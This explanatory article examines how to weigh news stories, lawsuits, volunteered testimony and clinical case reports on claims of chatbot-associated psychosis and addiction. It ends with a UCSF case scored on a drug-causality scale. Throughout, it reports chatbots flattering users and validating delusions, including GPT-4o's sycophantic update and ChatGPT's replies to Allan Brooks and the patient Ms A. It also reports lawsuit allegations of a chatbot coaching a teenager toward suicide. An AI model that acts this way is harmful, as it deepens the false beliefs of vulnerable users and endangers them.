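# How to weigh anecdotes, news cases and clinic reports when a new AI harm is claimed

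## What is being claimed about AI and mental illness

Since 2025, newspapers, psychiatrists and treatment centres have described two problems among heavy users of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Some users come to hold beliefs with no basis in reality, a problem popularly called "AI psychosis". Others find they cannot stop using chatbots, which is popularly called "AI addiction". Neither is a recognised diagnosis, and psychiatrists disagree about how much chatbots are to blame.

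Psychosis is a serious loss of contact with reality. Its symptoms include delusions (false beliefs that withstand evidence), hallucinations and disorganised thoughts (*Truth, Romance and the Divine*, Scientific American). The chatbot cases mostly involve delusions. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) notes that hallucinations and disordered thinking appear far less often in the available accounts. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), objects that the popular name, "AI psychosis", implies that AI causes the psychosis, which nobody has shown (*Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, UCSF Magazine, 2026). He prefers "AI-associated psychosis", meaning psychotic symptoms, mostly delusions, that begin or worsen during intensive chatbot use, whatever the reason.

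AI addiction is a proposed label for chatbot use that a person cannot control and that harms their work, study, relationships or self-care. Clinicians call this harm functional impairment, and the definition requires it. Someone who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day but whose life is otherwise in order is therefore a heavy user but not addicted.

### How the claims arose

The psychosis claim began as a prediction in an August 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* by Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University Hospital in Denmark, who had tried out chatbots himself. In a passage that The Week's *ChatGPT psychosis* quotes, he observed that talking with a chatbot feels very much like talking with a person, even though the user knows it is a machine. He thought this mismatch could bring on delusions in people prone to psychosis, especially if the replies confirmed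 far-fetched ideas. He had no patients to cite, and his examples, as Dolan (2025) recounts in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, were imagined, such as a user who believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot.

Two years later, in 2025, the *New York Times* described an accountant who asked ChatGPT about simulation theory and later spent up to 16 hours a day talking to it, and *Rolling Stone* described people who took the chatbot for a divine mentor. Monthly views of Østergaard's editorial rose from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June. The rise coincided with an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that critics called overly sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with users and flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Users, relatives and journalists wrote to Østergaard with similar accounts, and in August 2025 he published a second editorial asking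 for proper research. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots and risk of delusions*, he calls himself "quite certain" of a causal relationship but says his opinion is uninteresting until someone tests it.

No one person coined the term "AI psychosis". Lehrer's *What is 'AI Psychosis'?* dates its first uses to 2025 and describes how it soon became a joke and a catch-all for any unhealthy relationship with AI. The phrase's popularity is therefore a poor guide to the number of patients.

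Clinical papers followed late that year. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) is probably the first peer-reviewed case report, a clinician's account of a single patient. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 15 cases, some of them from the press. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) found seven articles on AI psychosis, six of which presented theory rather than observations.

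The language of AI addiction came from gambling and video games. Sarma's group is building a questionnaire for problematic chatbot use from warning signs psychiatrists already use for both: hiding the habit, doing worse at work or school, and trying and failing to stop. The group adds three candidate signs of its own: being unable to finish tasks without a chatbot, preferring it to family and friends, and trusting it over human experts or crediting it with feelings.

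*Rise of the 12-step program for AI addiction* (Coleman, 2026) describes online support groups modelled on Alcoholics Anonymous. These groups are good evidence that people want help, but their format assumes addiction and cannot test for it. Academics disagree about whether AI is addictive. In CNA's *If AI is addictive, who is responsible* (2026), one academic maintains that a significant amount of data links heavy use to addictive behaviour. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies, which concluded that the studies fall short of showing a distinct behavioural addiction.

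### What the diagnostic manuals contain

Official diagnoses of mental illness come from two manuals. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the DSM, whose current edition is DSM-5-TR, and the World Health Organization publishes the ICD, now ICD-11. They define each disorder so that clinicians in different hospitals give the same condition the same name and researchers count the same thing. As of early December 2026, neither lists AI-associated psychosis or AI addiction.

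Clinicians can still give these patients an existing diagnosis, such as schizophrenia or brief psychotic disorder. Lehrer thinks the closest fit is usually delusional disorder, in which one or more delusions last at least a month without other prominent psychotic symptoms. Olisaeloka and colleagues find that the reported cases do not map directly onto any existing category. Either way, the lack of a separate diagnostic entry bears only on whether the illness needs its own name, not on whether people fall ill.

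### Four separate claims

"AI psychosis is real" can mean at least four things. Take a man who, after weeks of long conversations with a chatbot, believes he has discovered a secret formula and stops going to work.

1. **Such cases occur.** The man exists, a competent clinician has examined him, and he really is deluded.
2. **AI use contributed in a given case.** Without the chatbot this man would have stayed well, or would have fallen ill later or less badly.
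3. **AI use raises the rate of illness in a population.** In his country more people per 100,000 develop psychosis each year than would have done so without chatbots.
4. **The condition is a distinct disorder.** His illness differs enough from delusional disorder and its neighbours, in symptoms, course or response to treatment, to deserve a separate diagnosis.

The same division applies to AI addiction. Even if a student can't stop using a chatbot, three questions remain. Did the chatbot cause her grades to fall, or did she turn to it because they were already falling? Are more students failing than before? Is her problem new, or is it a familiar compulsion that now involves a chatbot?

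Each claim can be true while the next is false. The man may be deluded, but he might have become so without a chatbot. Chatbots might trigger illness in a few dozen vulnerable people. That would be serious for them, but the cases would be too few to show up in national statistics. A cause can also make an existing illness more common without creating a new one. Unemployment, for example, raises the rate of depression, but neither manual lists an "unemployment depression". *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (2025) takes a similar position, treating the cases as familiar psychopathology in a contemporary form while accepting that chatbots make the possible consequences more serious.

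Writers nevertheless shift from one claim to another. PsyPost, a psychology news site, ran Dolan's 2025 article with the headline that Østergaard, it appears, "was right". The new evidence since 2023 was emails and press stories. These support the claim that cases occur, but Østergaard's hypothesis was that chatbots help bring on delusions. The shift is starker in Harrison Dupré's *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions of Users…* (2026). In the rest of the headline, chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm, but in the article's summary, heavy use only "can be linked to" it.

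Readers can also mistake clinicians' impressions for claims about rates. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, says in Harvard's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* that the news led him to expect a wave of patients, which never came. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed a rise in patients with AI-related delusions. Both impressions may be accurate, but a claim about rates requires a count of the people who became ill, a count of everyone at risk, and some estimate of how many would have become ill without AI.

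### Association, base rates and bias

Two things are associated when they occur together more often than they would by chance. One causes the other only if changing the first would change the second. A case in which someone develops delusions after heavy chatbot use does not establish even an association, because it includes no comparison with people who used chatbots and stayed well, or who fell ill without using them.

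The base rate of an illness is how often it occurs, regardless of the suspected cause. Suppose that 30 in every 100,000 adults have a first episode of psychosis each year. Among 100 million adult chatbot users, 30,000 would then fall ill in a year even if chatbots had no effect, and many would have typed their delusions into a chatbot beforehand. A newspaper could publish many true stories about people in this group alone.

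OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported in October 2025 that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) applies this much-quoted figure to over 800 million weekly users and arrives at half a million people. That number matters for planning crisis support, but it doesn't show how many of those people would have been ill that week anyway.

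Selection bias arises when the cases people see differ systematically from the cases that exist. Someone who uses a chatbot all day without harm has no reason to contact a psychiatrist, and no journalist will ask to interview them. Augustin and colleagues point out that reported cases were severe enough to reach a clinic or the press, and that the number of intensive users who stay well is unknown. Without that number, nobody can calculate a risk from the reports.

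Confounding occurs when a third factor could explain both the chatbot use and the illness. Torous warns that press accounts may omit a family history of schizophrenia, and that the people in them have often been staying up all night and isolating themselves. Lost sleep is harder to classify. If grief keeps a woman awake and she spends the nights talking to a chatbot, sleeplessness is a rival explanation for her psychosis. But if talking to the chatbot keeps her awake, the chatbot does harm through lost sleep, and an analyst who adjusts for sleeplessness will remove part of the harm they are trying to measure.

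The early reports still have some value. A pattern of similar cases can be what medicine calls a safety signal, which justifies an investigation but doesn't establish a cause.

### Which way the influence runs

If a patient's chat records showed that his time with a chatbot tripled in the month before he entered hospital, several different sequences of events could explain the increase.

The chatbot may have brought on the illness. Psychiatrists already accept that lost sleep and certain drugs can trigger psychosis. In López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Sarma allows that chatbot use could be another trigger. He considers this unlikely in a person with no underlying vulnerability, but does not rule it out.

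The illness may also have come first and led to the chatbot use. Sarma has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers at the start of a manic episode. The showers are an early sign of the mania and don't cause it. A person developing psychosis might similarly talk to a chatbot for longer, and about stranger things.

Intensive chatbot use and mental illness may also reinforce each other. Olisaeloka and colleagues find it equally plausible that existing vulnerability leads to intensive use, which then makes the condition worse. Augustin and colleagues propose a mechanism they call an amplification spiral. A user types in a suspicion, and the model's reply echoes the user's wording, works in details from the user's own history, and agrees. The user takes the reply as confirmation and returns more certain, with more material for the next reply to build on. A friend would eventually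 object or end the conversation. There is separate evidence for each of these features of chatbot output, but their combined effect on delusions is still a hypothesis. Augustin and colleagues also acknowledge that the spiral does not by itself explain why only a minority of users are affected.

Finally, a third factor such as bereavement, isolation or stimulant medication may cause both the long hours and the illness, without either affecting the other.

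Limiting chatbot use would prevent cases of psychosis if the use brings them on, but not if heavy use is merely an early sign, though a sudden increase might then alert a family in time. Dated chat logs can help establish the order of events, and psychiatrists at UCSF and Stanford University plan to compare patients' logs with their treatment records. But psychosis can build for months before anyone notices, so heavy use that precedes the diagnosis may still have followed the first symptoms.

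### Catalyst, amplifier, co-author, object

In 2026, Torous, the computer scientist Matthew Flathers and the patient adviser Spencer Roux proposed in *The Lancet Digital Health* sorting cases by the part the AI played, rather than by whether they are "AI psychosis". The example of a catalyst below comes from Lehrer, and the other examples come from Torous.

| Role of the AI | What happens | Example |
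|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Psychotic symptoms begin in a person with no previous psychotic illness | A father with no psychiatric history asks about pi and, over 300 hours of conversation, develops delusions about mathematics that alters reality |
| Amplifier | Existing symptoms get worse | A patient who has been managing an illness well begins a chatbot romance, sleeps less and withdraws from people |
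| Co-author | User and chatbot develop a harmful story over many exchanges, which encourages the user to act | A British teenager breaks into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen |
| Object | The delusion is about the AI | A person who is developing schizophrenia decides that the chatbot has supernatural powers |

The roles differ in how much they imply about cause. A chatbot can be the object of a delusion without having contributed to it, as the television has long been for people who believe it is speaking to them. Torous expects that the person in the last example would probably develop schizophrenia even without the chatbot. Calling the AI a catalyst is a much stronger claim, because it requires showing that the person was unlikely to fall ill otherwise. Torous believes such cases are very rare. Augustin and colleagues add that these cases may involve a different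 process from schizophrenia, closer to how people gradually drift into conspiracy theories or cults.

The Vanderbilt team applied these roles to 28 patients whose psychosis they connected with chatbot use, using a rating system that nobody has clinically validated. They judged the AI an amplifier in 64% of cases (about 18 patients), the object in 21%, and rarely a catalyst. Yet 61% of the patients were in their first episode of psychosis. Only 11 had had an earlier episode, so at least seven of the amplifier cases must have been first episodes. Torous reserves the amplifier role for patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions, while the Vanderbilt raters evidently also counted symptoms that had appeared before the first full episode. Under Torous's definition, some of those first-episode patients might have counted as catalyst cases, and the catalyst role would look less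 rare.

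## News stories, lawsuits and collected testimony

Judging whether a chatbot was a catalyst or only an amplifier requires knowing about the person's earlier mental health, which news stories often leave out. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) examined 71 articles about people who had a psychiatric crisis after using a chatbot. In 38 of the articles, they could not establish whether the person had been mentally ill before.

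### 71 articles about 36 cases

Chung and colleagues searched Google News in a private browser window so their browsing history would not affect the results. They paired terms such as "ChatGPT" and "AI companion" with terms such as "psychosis", "suicide" and "hospitalization", and screened the first 100 results of each search. They kept articles in English or French, from recognised news outlets, about a specific person whose crisis coincided with chatbot use. Of 214 articles, 71 qualified. Two coders then recorded the outcome, the evidence and the wording about cause in each. They did not check the articles against medical or court records, because they were studying the coverage itself.

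Of the 61 articles whose outcome the coders could classify, 35 (57.4%) reported a death by suicide and 12 reported admission to a psychiatric hospital. The evidence was usually a chat log or screenshots (34 of 61), less often the family's testimony (8) or a legal complaint (7). Only one article relied on a police or medical document. Chung and colleagues had expected journalists to overstate the link with chatbots, but most worded it carefully, with 33 articles using "alleged" and only five using "caused". However, only four of the 71 articles mentioned any rival explanation.

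The 57.4% figure for suicide is a share of articles, not of people. Chung and colleagues call the 61 "cases" in their abstract, but the 71 articles concern only 36 cases, so the 61 must be articles. Their tables also count articles throughout. Suppose one person dies by suicide and four others go to hospital, and newspapers run 12 stories about the death and one about each of the others. Then 75% of the stories are about a suicide, though only 20% of the people died. In their discussion, Chung and colleagues mention "at least 3 cases of suicide or suicide attempts" in which relatives or clinicians thought a chatbot had played a part. The true number of deaths in their material lies somewhere between 3 and 35.

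Their figures for young people need the same caution. Of 21 articles about minors, 19 described a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults. Two heavily covered deaths, those of the teenagers Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, could account for most of the 19.

The search also favoured some stories over others. Three of the five supplementary queries named suicide or self-harm, and none of the queries mentioned addiction. Although the search covered the period from November 2022, every article it found appeared between September 2025 and January 2026, when a group of families and former users sued OpenAI. The stories that made "AI psychosis" famous appeared earlier, in spring and summer 2025. The review also has no outcome category for psychosis, so it gives no count of people with delusions.

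### How one person becomes several cases

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT about pi in May 2025. He came to believe that he and the chatbot had invented mathematics that could break encryption, and he warned government authorities in the United States and Canada. Nobody answered, and he began to have doubts. He then put the claims to Google's Gemini and eventually got the answer that they were impossible, as he recounts in Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026).

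Brooks told his story to the *New York Times*, helped found a support group called the Human Line Project, and sued OpenAI in November 2025. He is almost certainly also the father in Lehrer's example of a catalyst. Researchers draw on the same small group of people. The 19 users in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a Stanford study, include people who came through the Human Line Project and people journalists had already written about. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that keeps a public list of AI incidents, then gave news of the study its own entry, *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026), where an AI-generated explanation classifies it as an incident.

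One man's case could appear in a newspaper, a court filing, a research sample and an incident list, and a reader could mistake these for four separate confirmations. Chung and colleagues guarded against this by giving every case an identifier and linking each article to it. Few other collections do this, and linking reports to cases is nearly impossible when the collection is anonymised.

### Testimony that people volunteered

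Etienne Brisson, a business owner from Quebec, started the Human Line Project in March 2025, after a relative became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and spent three weeks in hospital against his will. Brisson looked for similar accounts on Reddit and invited the people who had posted them to fill in a Google form. In the first week he wrote to about 25 people, and about ten replied. Six of those replies described a death or a hospitalisation. Brisson had contacted these people because they had posted about a crisis, so the high proportion doesn't show how common such outcomes are among chatbot users.

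The group grew quickly. By December 2025 it had gathered data from about 200 members, according to The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025). The Slop's *AI chatbots fueling dangerous delusions*, summarising a BBC report, later put the collection at 414 cases from 31 countries. The two figures count different things, since many members are relatives of the person affected. Growth in either figure shows how well known the group has become, which may not match the growth of the problem.

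The Human Line Project also puts members in touch with lawyers. In The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, Brisson recalls that his first reaction was "this is the next mass tort", meaning a wave of injury claims against the same industry. His contact with Meetali Jain, director of the Tech Justice Law Project, led to a series of suits against OpenAI. One was brought by Brooks, whom Brisson had by then hired. None of this implies bad faith, but people who think their chatbot was incidental to their illness have little reason to join.

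The largest analysis of this testimony is *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, by Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026). They took 237 responses submitted through a form on the Human Line Project's website between August 2025 and February 2026, and removed duplicates and responses with too little detail. That left 95 first-hand accounts and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. A pair of raters with clinical experience read each account, and a third settled disagreements.

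The raters found delusions clearly present in 102 of the 185 accounts. Before the third rater stepped in, they had agreed on this question 71% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. Hospitals had admitted 39 of the people, and four of the second-hand accounts described a suicide. Respondents described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs in 59 accounts (32%), including 50 of the 102 with clear delusions (49%). The raters had only these descriptions, not transcripts, and respondents who didn't mention validation may not have thought to include it.

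Earlier mental illness appears in 32.4% of the accounts, but relatives and friends were not asked about earlier diagnoses, so the other two thirds of these people had not necessarily been healthy. Among people who reported on themselves, the proportion was 54.7%. Other differences between the two groups also closely match differences in the questions they were asked.

| Feature | First-hand accounts (95) | Second-hand accounts (90) | Question on the second-hand form |
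|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% | None |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | Whether the person isolated themselves |
| Belief that the AI is conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% | Whether the person called the AI conscious, alive or real |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% | None |
| Beliefs validated by the chatbot | 37.9% | 25.6% | None |

Nobody asked the relatives about loss of insight, and they still described it far more often, so the form's wording can't explain everything. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people in the middle of a delusion cannot see that they have lost insight, and that relatives may write in about the more severe cases. But the form also had questions about what type of harm had been "caused" and how the person had changed "after connecting with the AI". Someone whose brother had been deteriorating for a year before he opened ChatGPT would have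 had to mention that without being asked. Morrin and colleagues, who include Brisson, present the results as an early safety signal and don't claim to show a rate or a cause.

Clinicians are better placed than relatives to recognise a delusion. In January 2026 more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their patients' use of chatbots to the *New York Times*. Most of the experiences were bad, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026), although some clinicians had patients who practised skills with a chatbot or used it as a sounding board. A psychologist at Vanderbilt had seen seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated during long conversations with AI. Others, including one who described a chatbot as a patient's "meth", were treating heavy use as an addiction.

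Becker's Behavioral Health does not report how many clinicians the newspaper approached or how many had no cases to report, so the figure of 100 can't be turned into a rate. One psychiatrist at the University of California, Davis, did give a total. She said chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of the roughly 30 people she evaluated in a year, but all of them were facing charges for violent felonies. Some of these cases probably appear in other reports too. The seven Vanderbilt patients may be among the 28 that the hospital's team later classified, and a healthcare worker who thought her dead brother was reaching her through a chatbot closely resembles the patient in the case report by Pierre and colleagues.

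### What lawsuits add, and what they distort

Unlike reporters and researchers, courts can compel a company to hand over complete chat logs and internal documents, and can question its employees under oath. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge in a San Francisco case ordered OpenAI to give an alleged stalker's chat logs to the lawyers of the woman suing the company. But most of this evidence emerges late in a case, if at all. On the day of filing, newspapers report the complaint, which is one side's account and is written to win the case.

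A lawsuit can end before the evidence is tested, as in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Her lawyers describe the suit as the first wrongful-death case against an AI company in the United States. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that Character.AI and its co-defendant Google had agreed to settle. A company may settle a strong claim to avoid a verdict or a weak one to avoid the expense, so the settlement is not evidence about what caused Setzer's death.

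*Raine v. OpenAI* is still pending. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT coached their son to kill himself. OpenAI responded in November that the full chat history shows otherwise, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it.

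Both sides are describing the same transcript, and both descriptions could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and also write things that make a suicide more likely. Earlier suicidal thoughts do not rule out a contribution from the chatbot, since a harmful reply would most endanger people who already have such thoughts. Someone independent would have to read the whole log to decide between the two accounts, and would still have to guess what the boy would have done without the chatbot.

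In February 2026 a judge combined the Raine case with 11 others, over the objection of Adam's father. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) also paused all 12 cases and barred motions to force disclosure until a coordinating judge took over. The coordinating judge approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

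Lawyers also influence which cases become public. They look for a grave injury, a surviving transcript and a defendant who can pay, so a person who had a bad month and recovered will rarely appear in court. In their request to combine the cases, the plaintiffs' lawyers called chatbot harm a "newly emerging mass tort" and stated as fact that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users", which psychiatrists are still investigating. Garcia's and Raine's suits centre on suicide. They are important evidence about chatbot safety but add little to the evidence for AI-associated psychosis. Brooks's suit bears more directly on psychosis.

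Counting lawsuits is no more reliable than counting articles as a way to count events. Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the same outside lawyers helped bring the complaints, which share large identical passages. In another case, a man killed his mother and then himself, and two suits followed, one for each estate. OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss one because of the other, and the judge refused, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

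Lawsuits and news coverage also reinforce each other. A complaint gives a journalist named people, a sequence of events and quotable documents, and Chung and colleagues think this helps explain why extreme cases dominate the press. They recorded whether there was legal action for 45 of their 71 articles, and 42 of those mentioned a lawsuit. Even if none of the other 26 articles did, 59% of the total would have.

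### How publicity produces reports

Health agencies learn about drug side effects partly from reports that doctors and patients send in voluntarily. After a public warning, more people connect their symptoms with the drug and report them, so the number of reports rises even if the drug is harming no more people than before. Drug-safety researchers call this notoriety bias. Suppose 1,000 people a month have a crisis in which a chatbot played some part, and 1% of them tell someone keeping count. That makes 10 reports a month. If a famous news story raises the share to 5%, there will be 50, though the number of crises hasn't changed.

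Chatbot cases have followed this route. James, a man in upstate New York, was trying to free what he took to be a sentient ChatGPT from OpenAI when he read the *New York Times* article about Brooks. According to Michigan Public, he recalls thinking, "Oh my God, this is what happened to me." He joined the Human Line Project, which the article mentioned, and now moderates its discussions. According to a story published by the Pulitzer Center, another man, Jim, had recovered from an episode involving the chatbot Grok when he came across an article about Brisson's group.

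A newspaper prompted both men's reports, but that doesn't make them false. James might have spent much longer in his delusion without the article. Notoriety bias does make comparisons over time unreliable. Most of the people in Morrin and colleagues' collection who gave a date said that the harm began between April and September 2025. OpenAI acknowledged in April that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and that change could well have caused such a cluster. But the Human Line Project's form went online in August, amid heavy coverage, and people reporting a recent crisis would have produced much the same pattern.

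Publicity can also change how people explain an illness. A family that has read about "AI psychosis" may give the chatbot a larger part in a breakdown than it would have two years earlier, when it might have blamed cannabis or overwork. The family may be right, but an account written after the coverage is not independent support for the coverage's claims.

### What journalists found first

Despite these distortions, reporters identified the problem before clinics did. The *New York Times* and *Rolling Stone* published their accounts months before the first peer-reviewed case report. A reporter can interview a family within a week, but a clinician has to get the patient's consent and find a journal, which takes several months. Psychiatrists have since relied heavily on the press. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, for example, teach other clinicians about the subject through five cases, including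 that of a young mother first described in the *New York Times*.

Chung and colleagues coded a company response for 60 articles, and in 27 of them the company had announced safety updates. OpenAI released its estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania after months of coverage, two months after the Raines sued. The timing suggests that public pressure helped, although OpenAI had admitted the sycophancy problem before Brooks asked about pi.

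A press report can look more reliable than it is when researchers reuse it. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, built 2,160 test scenarios from 18 reported cases in which, they write, AI "demonstrably contributed" to severe harm. This is a sensible way to find situations worth testing. But a news report with a chat log rarely demonstrates that AI contributed to the harm, and a later author who cites the paper for that point will be indirectly citing the original news stories.

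### Which claims this evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for the claim that such cases occur. Transcripts, relatives' accounts and reports from clinicians who examined their own patients all describe people who came to hold extraordinary beliefs during long conversations with chatbots, and it is not credible that all of these sources are wrong. It is less certain how many of these people were clinically psychotic, because so few of the accounts include a medical document.

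Chat logs are stronger evidence that AI use contributed to a given case than the order of events alone, because they can show a chatbot proposing an idea and defending it against the user's doubts. Brooks's logs are among the best public examples. He had no history of mental illness, and when he objected that he had not even finished high school, ChatGPT replied that this gave him a unique perspective. He gave up the belief when a different chatbot contradicted it, which fits the view that ChatGPT had been sustaining it. But delusions, by definition, withstand evidence, so Brooks may have been thoroughly misled rather than delusional in the psychiatric sense.

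None of this material includes a count of the users who stayed well, so it can't support the claim that AI use raises the rate of illness. It also doesn't show a distinct disorder, because it includes no comparison with patients whose delusions had nothing to do with AI. The evidence for AI addiction is even weaker. Morrin and colleagues' raters found compulsive chatbot use in 24 of 185 accounts, and the clinicians who spoke of addiction were describing how they treat particular patients.

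## Clinical case reports and case series

Outsiders can rarely read the medical records of people in news stories and lawsuits. A case report provides much of this information. A clinician who examined the patient describes the symptoms, earlier illnesses, medication, test results and treatment, so that other doctors can judge whether the conclusion follows.

If a psychiatrist finds that a woman with no history of psychosis became deluded during long conversations with a chatbot, that one case is enough to prove that this can happen. A good record also establishes the order of events, sometimes to the hour, and tests can rule out some other explanations, such as street drugs or a thyroid disorder.

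Case reports can't show how common the problem is, because clinicians tend to write up the patients who surprise them. They also can't show the average effect of chatbots. Suppose that for every million users, chatbots cause psychosis in one and lead two others to see a doctor in time to avoid it. Chatbots would then prevent more psychosis than they cause, even though every published case of harm could be true.

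### Judging cause in one patient

Doctors have long faced the same problem when judging whether a drug caused a side effect. They ask whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, faded when the patient stopped, and came back when the patient started again, and whether anything else could explain it. A man who gets a rash two days after starting an antibiotic may have got it by coincidence, but that is unlikely if the rash clears when he stops the tablets and returns within hours of the next one.

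The Naranjo scale, which C. A. Naranjo and colleagues in Toronto published in 1981, assigns points to the answers to ten such questions, for a total between −4 and 13. The scorer adds 2 points if the reaction began after the patient took the drug, 2 more if it returned on re-exposure, and another 2 if nothing else could have caused it. If something else could have, the scorer subtracts 1. The scale classes the drug as a "definite" cause at 9 points or more, "probable" at 5 to 8, "possible" at 1 to 4, and "doubtful" at 0 or less.

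The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which collects side-effect reports from around the world for the WHO, uses the WHO-UMC categories, which don't involve points. A "certain" reaction has plausible timing, improves in a plausible way when the patient stops the drug, has no other explanation and, where doctors need the extra proof, returns when the patient takes the drug again. For a "probable" reaction, other explanations need only be unlikely, and re-exposure isn't required. A reaction is "possible" if the timing fits but another drug or an illness could also explain it.

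The four basic questions are still the right ones to ask, but these tools are less suited to judging whether a chatbot caused psychosis than whether an antibiotic caused a rash. Episodes of psychosis often end and return on their own. Hospitals usually start medication just as the patient's chatbot use is interrupted, so either change could explain an improvement. Chatbot use also has no fixed dose, because the replies depend on the user and the version of the model.

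### The UCSF case

The patient whom Pierre and colleagues call Ms A was a 26-year-old medical professional who knew how language models work. She had never been psychotic or manic, but she had been diagnosed with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), for which she took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate.

After about 36 hours without proper sleep while on call, the patient began using GPT-4o, partly for mundane questions and partly to learn whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. During another sleepless night, she pressed the chatbot to "unlock" information about him and told it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but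 it also listed traces of him online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated, talking fast, and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother.

The timing is consistent with the chatbot having contributed, since Ms A's first psychosis began within days of her first conversations with it. But the idea about her brother was her own, and she had it after a day and a half with little or no sleep. Her sense that she was "supposed to find" him may have been the start of the delusion. The logs therefore show ChatGPT developing an idea she already had. Pierre and colleagues conclude that it helped the delusions to form and was more than a passive object such as a television.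 That is a fair reading of how the delusion got its content, but the logs can't show whether Ms A would have become psychotic that week without ChatGPT.

Her recovery doesn't show what caused the delusions either. The hospital stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant, tried three antipsychotics in turn and gave her a sedative to help her sleep. After seven days she went home free of delusions. Any of these changes, or the interruption of her chatbot use, could have helped.

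Before she relapsed, her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and the antidepressant. (According to the abstract, Ms A stopped the antipsychotic herself, but the fuller account attributes the decision to the psychiatrist.) She had also gone back to ChatGPT, which at first sight makes the relapse look like the rash coming back. She had named it Alfred and was using it for a kind of therapy and for long discussions of whether a man liked her. Three months after the first episode, following a period of poor sleep during air travel, she again believed that she was in contact with her brother, and she thought that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. The hospital restarted the antipsychotic, and she left after three days without persistent delusions.

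Before the second episode, Ms A had resumed using the chatbot, but she was also taking the stimulant and antidepressant again, sleeping too little, and no longer taking the antipsychotic. Her account had also moved to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues report that the new delusions arose largely without its encouragement. They accept that this supports a coincidental role for the chatbot. Lost sleep immediately preceded both episodes, while encouragement from ChatGPT clearly preceded only the first. A clean test would have kept her sleep and medication steady while she resumed the long conversations, but it would be unethical for a doctor to arrange one.

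Scoring the first episode and the relapse on the Naranjo scale shows how much the evidence for causation depends on the relapse. The scale was designed for drug reactions, so the scores are only an illustration.

| Question | Strict score | Generous score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it begin after the exposure? | +2 | +2 | Psychosis followed within days |
| Did it improve when the exposure stopped? | 0 | +1 | She improved, but on antipsychotics and with more sleep |
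| Did it return with the exposure? | 0 | +2 | It returned, but at least four other things had changed |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | −1 | Stimulant, antidepressant, lost sleep |
| Is there objective confirmation? | +1 | +1 | Hospital doctors observed the psychosis |
| **Total** | **2 (possible)** | **5 (probable)** | The other five questions score 0 |

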